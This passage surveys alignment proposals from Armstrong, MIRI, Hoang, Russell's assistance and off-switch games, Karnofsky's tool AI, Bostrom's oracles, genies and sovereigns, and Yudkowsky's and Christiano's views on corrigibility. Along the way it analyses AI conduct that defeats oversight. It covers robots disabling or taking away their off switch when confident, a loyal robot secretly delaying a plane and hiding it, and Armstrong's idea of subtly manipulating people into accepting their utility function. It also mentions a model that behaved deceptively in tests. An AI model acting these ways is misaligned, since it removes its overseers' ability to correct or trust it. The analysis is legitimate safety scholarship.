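In a separate post, *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong gave reasons to hesitate about adding people's utility functions together. Many people have preferences about how others should live, and a plain sum might give the majority too much power. An AI could ignore all preferences about other people, but that would include the wish that others have basic rights. Armstrong was more attracted to removing only the wish for others to suffer, such as wanting someone lowered slowly into boiling acid. He wasn't sure where to draw the line, since wanting an opponent to lose at chess seemed fine to him.

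This filter can conflict with the unanimity condition. Suppose that two enemies each lose 1 from a feud but gain 2 from the other's misery. Both want the feud, and their utilities add up to 2. Without the spite, they add up to −2, so the AI ends a feud that both wanted to continue. The AI still maximizes a sum, but of edited utilities, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to edit them.

Armstrong's agenda doesn't presuppose a single powerful AI. He was trying to build one person's utility function, which any number of machines could use. He did often have a very powerful AI in mind, though. He placed his work in the tradition of Friendly AI, and he hoped that a powerful AI would produce gains so large that people would accept uneven shares instead of fighting over the weights. But he thought that even a rough version of the utility function would help with more limited designs. For example,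 an AI meant to have little impact has to treat a nuclear war as mattering more than an orange light.

### MIRI's agenda and Hoang's roadmap

Five years earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) had set out the problem that Armstrong was trying to solve. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a system that cures cancer by kidnapping people for experiments. They thought that nobody could write out everything the operators had in mind, so the system would have to learn it. The system would also have to want what the operators want, because understanding them wouldn't be enough, just as people know why evolution made sex pleasurable but use contraceptives anyway.

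A system that learns from examples of happy humans may build machines that only imitate happiness, a danger Yudkowsky had pointed out to Hibbard. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the system to notice which questions its examples leave open and ask about them. They also wanted a way to extract an operator's preferences from a model of the operator, and they wanted it to keep working as the model becomes more accurate. Partial preferences are a proposal for doing this.

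They said little about whose preferences should count. In a footnote, they mentioned all humans or all sapient creatures as alternatives to the operators. They warned that total control over a superintelligence would give a few people unprecedented power, and concluded that designers should also serve everyone else's interests, but offered no formula for doing so.

Hoang (2018), in *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment*, did suggest one, and it isn't a sum. He divided the work among five components with human names. Erin collects data, and Dave works out the likely state of the world. Charlie scores how desirable that state is, Bob turns the scores into rewards, and Alice acts to earn them. Charlie's scores should reflect people's extrapolated wishes, an idea Hoang took from coherent extrapolated volition.

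Hoang suggested combining people's scores by taking the median, or a lower point such as the tenth percentile to protect minorities. Suppose that 85 people out of 100 give one policy a 10 and the other 15 give it a 0, while everyone gives a second policy a 4. The first policy wins on the sum, 850 to 400, and on the median, 10 to 4. At the tenth percentile, the second policy wins, 4 to 0. With only two people, the tenth percentile is the score of whoever is worse off, so the rule can reject a coin toss that both would prefer. Hoang didn't discuss this problem, but he noticed that John's 5 may not mean the same as Jane's 5.

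Armstrong also wanted many Alices, Bobs and Charlies, so that the system would survive if some crashed or were hacked. Companies could use the shared rewards in their own AIs. He worried that the Alices might compete with each other, but he saw no need for one to rule the rest. His roadmap therefore keeps a common scale of what is desirable but gives up the single AI.

### Discovered or constructed

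Readers of Armstrong's agenda asked what would make its result correct. One commenter argued that the utility function exists in the AI's model of a person, not in the person, so once programmers have chosen the model and the procedure, the AI has no "actual preferences" left to check its answer against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was why he wrote of synthesizing a utility function rather than learning one. He thought it was dangerous to assume that there was a true one to discover, because nobody who believed this had an effective method for finding it.

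Armstrong proposed judging the result by whether it avoids disaster. If an AI gave equal weight to total and average happiness, changing the balance to 55–45 might produce a completely different world, but he thought people should find the two worlds about equally acceptable. If a small change in the method turns a good world into a terrible one, the whole approach is flawed. The test is sensible, but programmers could run it only on small simulated worlds before they had to trust the answer.

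The person might also reject the utility function built for her. Armstrong expected that if an AI told people what they really prefer, nearly all of them would disagree, whatever the answer was. He suggested involving people in building the function, which would bring the plan closer to Russell's assistance games. He also suggested that, if the function was safe enough, the AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter replied that anyone who found out about the manipulation would have more reason to rebel.

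The full definition involves millions of answers to questions that nobody will ever ask, but Armstrong argued that an AI could approximate it and still avoid the worst mistakes. For example, an AI might consider ending all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain. We can see that most people would hate this, so a very intelligent AI could see it too.

A commenter pointed out that if a separate procedure produces the utility function and hands it to the AI, the AI's intelligence can't improve the procedure. Armstrong answered that programmers would give the AI the function's definition, along with acceptable ways to approximate it. This answers the objection about approximation, but an AI that approximates a bad definition well will still do the wrong thing. When the commenter asked how anyone could be confident in the definition, Armstrong referred him to the rest of the agenda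 and said it needed more research.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is a longer reply that is sympathetic to the project but doubts that humans should design so many of its parts by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years building human concepts into their models, and then much larger models with far fewer of those concepts did better. The reply also questions the meta-preferences, because people often recommend ways of reasoning that would be disastrous if an AI adopted them.

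Armstrong answered the point about image recognition in the Future of Life Institute interview. Researchers in that field can check whether a program has labeled a picture correctly, so they can find out whether their hand-built parts help. Nobody has a correct copy of human values to check an AI against. An AI can't learn from more data that it has oversimplified those values, so programmers have to build in some protection against that. This is a good reason for some hand-built rules, but it also means that nobody can easily check whether the rules are right.

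### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong had told one commenter that ordinary machine learning could not yet extend a preference such as "conscious beings should have good experiences" to every possible physical system. By 2022 this kind of problem had become his main subject. He was working at a company called Aligned AI on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where its old definition no longer works. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he compared it to what physicists did with the concept of energy when relativity replaced Newton's theory.

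Armstrong's test case used pictures of faces. In the training data, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has the word "sad". The AI therefore can't tell from this data whether its reward depends on the face or the word. When it meets a smiling face marked "sad", it should come up with both possibilities. Armstrong called having humans choose between them a stopgap for current systems, though many people thought he was relying on it. He thought that getting the AI to come up with the right possibility was most of the difficulty.

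Armstrong denied that human values have any "true essence" for the AI to find, but he still wanted the AI's values to change coherently. He thought an AI that extends its values should behave as if it had always been uncertain about one utility function and was now learning more about it. He warned that things go badly otherwise, and said many theorems showed this.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* later criticized utility functions for neglecting the possibility that some human values can't be measured on one scale. Armstrong had already granted part of this on the AXRP podcast, where he said that for most people the value of the *Mona Lisa* in human lives is undefined. This didn't trouble him, because most of the answers people might settle on lead to a world that still has both art and people. When several answers are possible, the AI could combine them cautiously, for instance by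 adding their logarithms. If two values are 1 and 9, their natural logarithms add up to about 2.2. If both are 5, the total is about 3.2, so the AI prefers the balanced outcome even though both pairs add up to 10.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, thought this would fail when the possibilities are opposites. He wants a high bank balance. An AI could conclude that he always will, or that he will want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that grows every day, reaches a certain length. All the evidence so far fits both conclusions. Armstrong replied that a sudden reversal is no more likely than a sudden doubling, so the two should roughly cancel out. They don't cancel exactly, since the average of −1 and 2 is 0.5, and the AI would treat Filan as caring half as much about his money. Filan asked how the AI would know that reversals are unlikely. Armstrong appealed to simplicity,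 and then to the meta-preferences in his 2019 agenda, because people would say, if asked, that they don't want their values to flip for no reason.

*Concept extrapolation key posts*, Armstrong's guide to his own writing on the subject, describes the approach as necessary and almost sufficient for aligning AI. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, June 2023), which he co-authored, again argued that it was necessary. In the AXRP interview he was more careful about whether it would work, and said that only experiments could settle how hard it is to extend human values safely to extreme situations.

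## Russell's assistance framing: one uncertain machine and many people

Armstrong wanted to settle how to define a person's utility function before a powerful AI acted on it. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley proposed that the AI start work without knowing the function. It would try to serve a person's preferences while still learning them, using her behavior as evidence.

### The assistance game

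*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot, which later papers call an assistance game. At each step both act, the world changes, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, a set of quantities that describe what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is, and it learns more by watching her. It chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the values of θ that it still considers possible.

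The robot learns the human's desires without adopting them as its own. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should conclude that she wants coffee but not start wanting coffee itself.

The human has a reason to teach the robot because they share a reward. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives an example with a human, Harriet, and a robot, Robbie. Harriet can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then Robbie can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55 cents, but Robbie knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. On her own, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would then make 90 staples, worth $49.50. If she makes one of each, he makes 50 of each, worth $50, so she gives up 10 cents on her own items to gain 50 cents on his. A robot that assumed she was acting as if it weren't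 there would wrongly conclude that she valued paperclips and staples equally.

### The off switch

Omohundro had argued that a chess-playing AI would resist any attempt to switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed how uncertainty about the goal can change this. Their robot can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to press the off switch. If the robot is off, the human's payoff is zero.

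Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, and the human knows what the action is worth to her, she allows it if it is worth +10 and switches the robot off if it is worth −10. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does better by not disabling its off switch.

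Whatever the robot believes, waiting for a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot is still maximizing expected utility, as a capable AI would under claim 1. Omohundro's chess player resists because it is already sure of its goal, so it learns nothing about what to do from a human's decision to stop it.

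### When the robot stops deferring

The result depends on the robot being uncertain about the action's value. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and any chance of a human mistake makes acting better.

Human mistakes reduce the value of waiting, even when the robot is unsure. In the example above, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 40 percent this falls to 2, the same as acting at once. If the robot is instead 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot goes ahead when the error rate is above 5 percent. In this example, the robot overrides the human whenever it thinks she is more likely than it is to be wrong.

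Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it reasonable for a self-driving car to ignore a toddler who tries to stop it on the way to preschool. But an overconfident AI could come to treat adults the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which plans were worth proposing.

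The robot may have another way to find out what the human wants. Suppose she makes mistakes 10 percent of the time, so that waiting is worth 5. If the robot could disable its switch, investigate for itself and learn for certain whether the action was good, it could expect a value of 6. The original model rules this out by making the human's decision the robot's only source of information. Russell adds that asking takes up people's time, which is valuable. In the first example, the robot would stop asking if the time each question took was worth more than 4 to the human.

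The robot may never have considered the human's true preferences. If Robbie is sure that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, but it is really worth 12, he will eventually become certain that it is worth 25. From then on he behaves like a machine with a fixed, wrong goal. Russell also imagines a robot that learns how much Harriet cares about each item on a list of climate concerns, such as sea level and rainfall. If the list omits the color of the sky, the robot will turn the sky orange for a slight improvement in the rest. Russell's remedy is to give every logically possible preference some probability and to let the robot guess at new items when Harriet's choices make no sense to it, though he knew of no working robot that could do this.

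### From small games to Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger game in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. Only the human can see the house plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

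A standard learning method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero learns to predict both the plan and the human's next moves, and uses those predictions to look ahead. Working with a simulated human on houses it had never seen, its assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. In a study with real players, participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. If a player broke one block off a wall that was too high, the AssistanceZero assistant would remove the other extra blocks.

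At one point, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warned that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the human from building to do the work itself. They hope to train language models in a similar way, by hiding a task from the model, letting it talk to a simulated user, and having another model judge whether it completed the task. The model being trained would then have a reason to ask questions. This training would require a good simulation of people, and the one for Minecraft came from 18 sessions with five players.

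In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues studied a human and an assistant who must work out each other's signals over many rounds. In the long run, their algorithms earn at least about 63 percent as much as the best fixed pair of strategies. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a standard conjecture about hard problems is false. The human's preferences can change between rounds, but not in response to earlier rounds, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that changes what its user wants.

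### Loyal robots and altruistic robots

All of these games have only one human. In *Human Compatible*, Russell briefly considers treating Harriet and Robbie as a model of humanity and its machines, "each construed monolithically". He rejects this because humanity isn't a single rational entity.

The simplest alternative is a loyal AI, which serves its owner and ignores everyone else. Russell imagines an owner, Harriet, who forgets her anniversary dinner and arranges to meet the secretary-general at the same time. Her robot, Robbie, resolves the conflict by causing a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Making Harriet legally liable would only give Robbie a reason to hide what he did. Even a law-abiding Robbie would walk past someone having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting. If Harriet were a sadist, he would look for ways to hurt people.

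Robin Hanson disagreed in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on Overcoming Bias. He thought Russell was imagining a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, he argued, the other robots will watch for cheating and work together to discourage it, and society will have no more trouble with smart robot servants than with smart human ones. This is a good reply if the robots are about equally capable, though people who don't own one would have little protection.

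Russell preferred robots that give equal weight to everyone's preferences, but he saw a practical difficulty he called the Somalia problem. Harriet comes home hungry, and her robot, Robbie, tells her that people in Somalia need him more and leaves. Since nobody would buy such a robot, Russell suggested that Robbie should have some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Hanson pointed out that any extra weight could again lead Robbie to harm others for Harriet's benefit. If cutting in line benefits Harriet by 1 and harms other people by 5, the total with equal weights is 1 − 5 = −4, so Robbie waits his turn. If he counts Harriet ten times, the total is 10 − 5 = 5, so he cuts in.

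### Adding up people's preferences

Russell's case for equal weights draws on Harsanyi. He accepts Harsanyi's principle that a person's own wants determine what is good for her, and he cites the theorem to support adding up utilities. He also reports Harsanyi's argument that an impartial agent should make the weights equal. Russell adds that if people hold different beliefs, the weights have to shift over time toward those whose beliefs prove accurate, a problem he studied with Nishant Desai and Andrew Critch in 2018.

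Robbie would still need to put different people's utilities on one scale, and their choices alone can't determine that scale. The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow concluded that comparing utilities between people was impossible or meaningless. Russell is much less pessimistic. If two people's smiles and brain responses are the same when they get a lollipop, he finds it odd to insist that one of them enjoys it a thousand times more. He would have machines start with a broad range of possible scales and narrow it down from observation and neuroscience. He also suggests using time as a common unit, for example by asking how a lollipop compares with five more minutes of waiting at an airport. This works only if five minutes of waiting is equally unpleasant for everyone.

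Russell doesn't think the "utility monster" is purely imaginary, because humans may already be utility monsters compared with rats. He expects differences between people to be fairly small. If he is right, a machine that maximizes the sum of utilities would not give everything to one person, but it could still favor people with somewhat stronger feelings.

He next considers how people feel about each other. Suppose Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a times Bob's, and Bob's utility is his own well-being plus b times Alice's. The sum of their utilities is then

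(1 + b) × Alice's well-being + (1 + a) × Bob's well-being.

If Bob is kind (b = 0.5) and Alice is selfish (a = 0), her well-being counts for 1.5 and his for only 1. Mennen's example of the egoist and the altruist had the same result. Russell replies that Bob would be content with this outcome, and asks anyone who finds that unrealistic to imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

If Alice is malicious enough that a = −2, Bob's well-being has a weight of −1, and Robbie would hurt him to please her. Harsanyi thought malicious preferences should not count, and Russell cautiously agrees. But envy and pride have the same mathematical effect and are much more common. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told Russell about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children.

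Russell hesitates to remove envy because Robbie may not be able to identify it. An Alice who cares about Bob at 0.5 but envies him at −0.3 behaves just like one who cares at 0.2 and feels no envy. With envy removed, Robbie should give Bob's well-being a weight of 1.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, but he can't tell the two cases apart. Russell also thinks pride may be essential to self-respect. As with Armstrong's filter for spite, removing any of these preferences can lead the AI to reject something that everyone wants.

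### Reasons to exaggerate

In the original game, Harriet wants the robot, Robbie, to understand her. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues showed in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) that when one robot serves several principals (the people on whose behalf it acts), a person may no longer want the robot to understand her, because it maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities while she cares only about her own.

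Suppose Ann and Bob each set a thermostat to show a robot what temperature they like, and the robot uses the average. Ann likes 20 degrees Celsius and Bob likes 24, so if they are both honest they get 22. But Bob can set his to 28, which makes the average 24. If Ann expects this, she can set hers to 12 and bring the average down to 20.

Fickinger and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small simulated world. The second person told the truth when the first had similar tastes and exaggerated when the first wanted something quite different. They explained it with a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. If nobody can ever gain by misleading a decision procedure, then either one person gets to choose or there are only two possible outcomes. (A procedure that uses chance can also pick at random among rules of these two kinds.)

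A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Pranksters fed it extreme examples and taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day. The paper proposes that people should have to live with the consequences of what they demonstrate. Bob would be less inclined to set the thermostat to 28 if he had to spend the afternoon in that heat. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth if a person's own demonstration matters as much to her as the robot's later choice, and everyone is honest if it matters enough.

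The remedy weakens as the robot becomes more important. In the first paper by Fickinger and colleagues, a person gives less weight to her own demonstration the more often the robot acts afterwards. People would therefore have the most to gain from misleading an AI that watched them briefly and then governed for centuries.

Honest demonstrations can also leave out preferences that the robot needs to know. Suppose two people give three options utilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest sum, 0.8, but neither person would choose it, so a robot that sees only their first choices would miss it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people take turns and rewarding only new choices, so that people gradually reveal the rest of their preferences.

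Both papers treat the sum as one possible goal for the robot, alongside maximizing the utility of whoever is worst off. The second paper doesn't cite Harsanyi, so his influence is much clearer in *Human Compatible* than in the formal work.

### How far this is a plan for one AI

Russell keeps expected utility and the sum of utilities, but he does not argue for a single AI. His examples are household robots with different owners. One cooks vegetarian food at home and meat for the neighbors who borrow it. He suggests machines could learn a separate model of each of the eight billion people on Earth and share what they learn. He expects new economic relationships to handle "billions of purely altruistic agents". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come closest to a single governing AI in *The Off-Switch Game*, where they say that, at the extreme, one player could represent the human race and the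 other all AI systems together.

Having many robots would not necessarily divide power. If they all maximized the same sum, shared their information and coordinated, they would make nearly the same decisions as one large AI, and probably the same mistakes. Hanson's loyal robots would be more independent of one another because their owners want different things.

The off-switch result is also harder to apply to a group, and the 2016 paper leaves the case of a second human to future work. Suppose an action is worth +10 to each of nine people and −10 to a tenth, who controls the switch. She presses it, although the sum is +80. The robot learns from her decision only that the action is bad for her, so a robot that maximizes the sum has a reason to take the switch away from her. A vote would be better evidence, but if six people each gain 1 and four each lose 5, the majority approves an action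 with a sum of −14. The robot will defer to a group only if it expects the group's decisions to follow the sum better than its own judgment does, and the designers still have to decide who takes part in those decisions.

Russell still thinks that machines should be uncertain about their goals. In October 2026 he spoke to The Information after OpenAI dropped a planned model that had behaved deceptively in tests. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, he called perfect alignment with human goals unattainable and regretted using the word "alignment" in 2014. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), a November summary of another interview, he proposed that an AI without enough information should put humanity's interests ahead of its user's.

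He also called for a universal shutdown mechanism, with a cryptographic code that a dangerous AI could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. The mechanism would have to work on an AI that lacks the motive of the robot in the 2016 game, which leaves its switch alone because it expects to benefit from the human's judgment.

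## Limited tasks, tools and obedient assistants in place of a sovereign

Russell's robots would act on their own and hold back only when a person's judgment seemed worth waiting for. Other writers wanted to limit the AI to giving advice, finishing one task and stopping, or helping whoever is in charge of it. Some of them doubted that a capable AI has to maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky still believed that it does, but he also gave up on the sovereign, at least as the first thing to build.

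### Tools instead of agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sketched his version of this idea in a 2011 exchange with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published by GiveWell (2011). Karnofsky (2012) gave the full version in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, which explains why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. The program has no goal that tricking her would serve. In his terms, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given their data. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so he expected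 that they could build a very intelligent tool. He also expected it to be far safer than an equally intelligent agent. People could even ask it for help in designing a Friendly AI.

Karnofsky questioned an assumption behind claim 1. He wrote that an observer could fit a utility function to the behavior of Google Maps, as to any behavior, but that nothing in the program is trying to maximize it. He complained that the Institute's writers simply assumed an AI would have a central utility function. Omohundro, for instance, had defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, which excludes tools by definition. The criticism was fair, because an agent can lose anything to a money pump only if it makes trades, and Google Maps doesn't make any.

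Yudkowsky replied soon afterwards that a planner powerful enough to matter would be very different from Google Maps. It took people fifteen years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and fifteen more to write a program that solves every position in 20. They did it by inventing new methods, so a tool that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code. People might also be unable to check its advice. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they would have to trust its prediction that the protein would fold correctly.

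A designer might respond by telling the program to choose answers that leave the user with accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. This is a good objection to a program that chooses its report by predicting how the reader will react. Karnofsky's tool wouldn't choose its words that way, because it was supposed to follow a fixed instruction to summarize. But a fixed summary of a plan with a million steps may tell the reader very little. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about the proposal, a commenter imagined a program that reports its best plan for peace on earth and invites the user to press Enter, with the result that two years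 later there is peace but nothing is left except crickets.

Yudkowsky mainly argued that building a tool safely would take the same specialists as building a Friendly AI. He didn't deny that a tool might be somewhat safer, and he left open whether it might be the best design.

Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of Friendliness, because applying them would take time, so the remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. But developers may build agents without being reckless. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said he ordinarily writes a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible.

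### Bostrom's comparison of four types

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added Karnofsky's tool to the oracle, the genie and the sovereign, and compared the four for safety.

| Type | What it does | Can people confine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Yes, more easily than the others |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits | Partly |
| Sovereign | Pursues open-ended goals on its own judgment | No |
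| Tool | Produces results without pursuing goals | Perhaps, depending on the design |

If confinement were all that mattered, an oracle would be safer than a genie, and a genie safer than a sovereign. People could also build several slightly different oracles, keep them from communicating, and trust an answer only when the oracles agree on it.

But whoever controls an oracle or a genie gains enormous power, and may be corrupt or foolish. Bostrom pointed out that designers could build a sovereign that gives no person or group special influence and resists later attempts to change its goals. If its goal were to do whatever is fairest, nobody would know in advance exactly what that meant, so rivals might agree more easily. He compared this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it.

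This argument is political and doesn't depend on coherence or on Harsanyi's theorem. An obvious drawback is that a sovereign that protects its goals against a corrupt operator will protect them just as well against a programmer who has found a mistake.

Bostrom doubted that the other types were as different from a sovereign as they look. A stop command works only on a genie that still obeys commands, and a genie that can predict its next order has little reason to wait for it. A tool may also be less passive than it sounds, because a powerful search can find solutions that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers had a program evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the usual capacitor. The finished circuit used its own wiring as a radio receiver and amplified signals from nearby computers. A much more powerful search for a way to reach some other goal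 might find a plan that starts with eliminating the people who could interrupt it. If software might start to behave like an agent anyway, Bostrom thought it would be better to build an agent on purpose and give it goals that programmers can inspect, though he did not reach a final ranking of the types.

In *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace doubted that human supervision would help as much as people hope. A genie can describe its plan before acting, but it has to leave out almost everything about the future it expects. If it is wrong about someone's values and doesn't realize it, it can't tell which details to point out. Supervision may also be too slow to compete. If a person needs one minute to approve each step, a thousand-step plan takes almost 17 hours to approve, however fast the AI is.

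### Yudkowsky's move to limited tasks

Yudkowsky's published plans changed between 2013 and 2015. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, he still expected his own institute, MIRI, or a project that shared its concerns, to build a Friendly AI. In June 2015 he began the Arbital entry *Task-directed AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason across many fields. A task-directed AGI follows a series of human orders, each limited enough that the AI can complete it with limited effort. Bostrom calls this kind of AI a genie. In March 2016, Yudkowsky wrote in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that MIRI and related organizations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on the idea.

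His reasons were practical. The AI could ask questions before and during a task. Explaining to a machine how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects is hard, but it may be easier than explaining everything people value. And an AI with a limited job may need only limited powers. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, put the principle as "don't run the search", which would be easier than making sure the search returns the right answer. He saw two obstacles. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to become more capable, and an AI can often work out a forbidden skill from more general ones. He thought this approach might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

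Yudkowsky's standard example was an AI that can paint cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars. A modest goal isn't enough to guarantee this. Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if one particular car is pink and 0 if it isn't. After one coat of paint, the AI is 99 percent sure of success. A second inspection raises this to 99.9 percent, and guards who stop anyone from repainting the car raise it to 99.99 percent. Each step adds a little expected utility and nothing else counts, so an AI that maximizes expected utility will take them all. He therefore listed "mild optimization", meaning an AI that doesn't try so hard, among the unsolved problems.

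Yudkowsky was still thinking in terms of expected utility. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, his fullest defense of claim 1, dates from 2017, two years after he started the entry on task-directed AI. He hadn't rejected coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal either. In his Arbital entry on CEV, he suggested that a project's first AI should probably carry out tasks and that its second could aim for CEV.

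One of those tasks had to be what he called a pivotal act, an intervention large enough to keep other people's AIs from destroying the world. MIRI published a version of this plan in November 2017. It called for an AI with the minimum abilities needed to end the immediate danger, which would give people time to decide about the long-term future. Like CEV in 2004, the plan needed one careful project to finish before the careless ones, but it left the later decisions to people.

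Yudkowsky called moral hazard the main drawback of a task-directed AI. Its users are tempted to favor themselves each time they give it an order, whereas the builders of a sovereign face that temptation mostly while designing it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned how much safety people would gain by giving the orders themselves. In an exchange below Arbital's entry, he compared an obedient AI with one that consults a human only occasionally and otherwise acts on its predictions of what she would say. If the second AI predicts correctly, it does what the obedient AI would do. If it makes mistakes, he expected most of them to be harmless, because predicting that she won't order her own death doesn't take a subtle understanding of human values. The obedient AI would be at a great disadvantage, because it would need people for every medium-term or long-term decision.

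Yudkowsky answered that a powerful search for plans the user would approve might find one that she would approve by mistake and that would kill her. Christiano agreed that something could go wrong if the AI designed its plans to get past her objections, but he thought nobody should build such an AI. Yudkowsky also thought a machine could learn to avoid unnecessary side effects, and to report the large ones, with much less knowledge of human values than it would need to judge what counts as harm. Christiano disagreed because he thought the machine would have to predict the user's views in both cases.

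### "AGI Ruin" and the first attempt

By June 2022, when Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", he expected both approaches to fail. The first was a sovereign based on CEV, which would have to match what extrapolated humanity wants so exactly that people could safely let it run with no way to stop it. He thought this was out of reach for a first attempt because what the AI has to learn is too strange and complicated. He also expected a failed attempt to kill everyone, leaving researchers no chance to learn from it.

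The second approach was to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't share all of people's values but lets them correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky thought this looked less hopeless than CEV, though still lethal. MIRI's researchers had failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people switch it off without trying to make them switch it off.

Suppose finishing its job is worth 10 to an AI, and being switched off is worth 0. The AI then gains by keeping people away from the switch. If the designers raise the value of being switched off to 12, it gains by provoking someone into pressing the switch. If they set both values at 10, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided the problem by making their robot uncertain about its goal, but this works only while the robot remains uncertain.

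Yudkowsky's belief in claim 1 therefore also made him pessimistic about the alternatives to a sovereign. He gave up CEV as a first project because he thought a first attempt would fail. He didn't argue that combining everyone's wishes was wrong, or that many AIs would govern better than one.

### Christiano's narrower aim

In 2018, Christiano's "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" proposed calling an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compared such an AI to a human assistant who is trying his hardest to help. If the assistant buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them, but she prefers oranges, he is still aligned with her. An aligned AI may likewise misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect.

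This requires much less of the AI than CEV does. The AI needs to understand, for instance, that its operator wants to stay alive and in control of her machines, but it doesn't have to know what humanity would want after years of reflection. An AI that gets this much right could still do real damage by mistake, but it would be trying to help her notice and correct it.

Christiano's definition does not by itself protect people other than the AI's operator. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred plans to murder Steve out of hatred, and CEV leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. An AI aligned with Fred in Christiano's sense might help him if he really wants Steve dead. Christiano meant to pick out one part of making AI go well, so he could leave Steve's protection to laws or other safeguards. He also did not need Harsanyi's theorem, because an AI with one operator does not have to add up different people's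 utilities, and different operators can have different AIs.

### Drexler's services and the pressure to build agents

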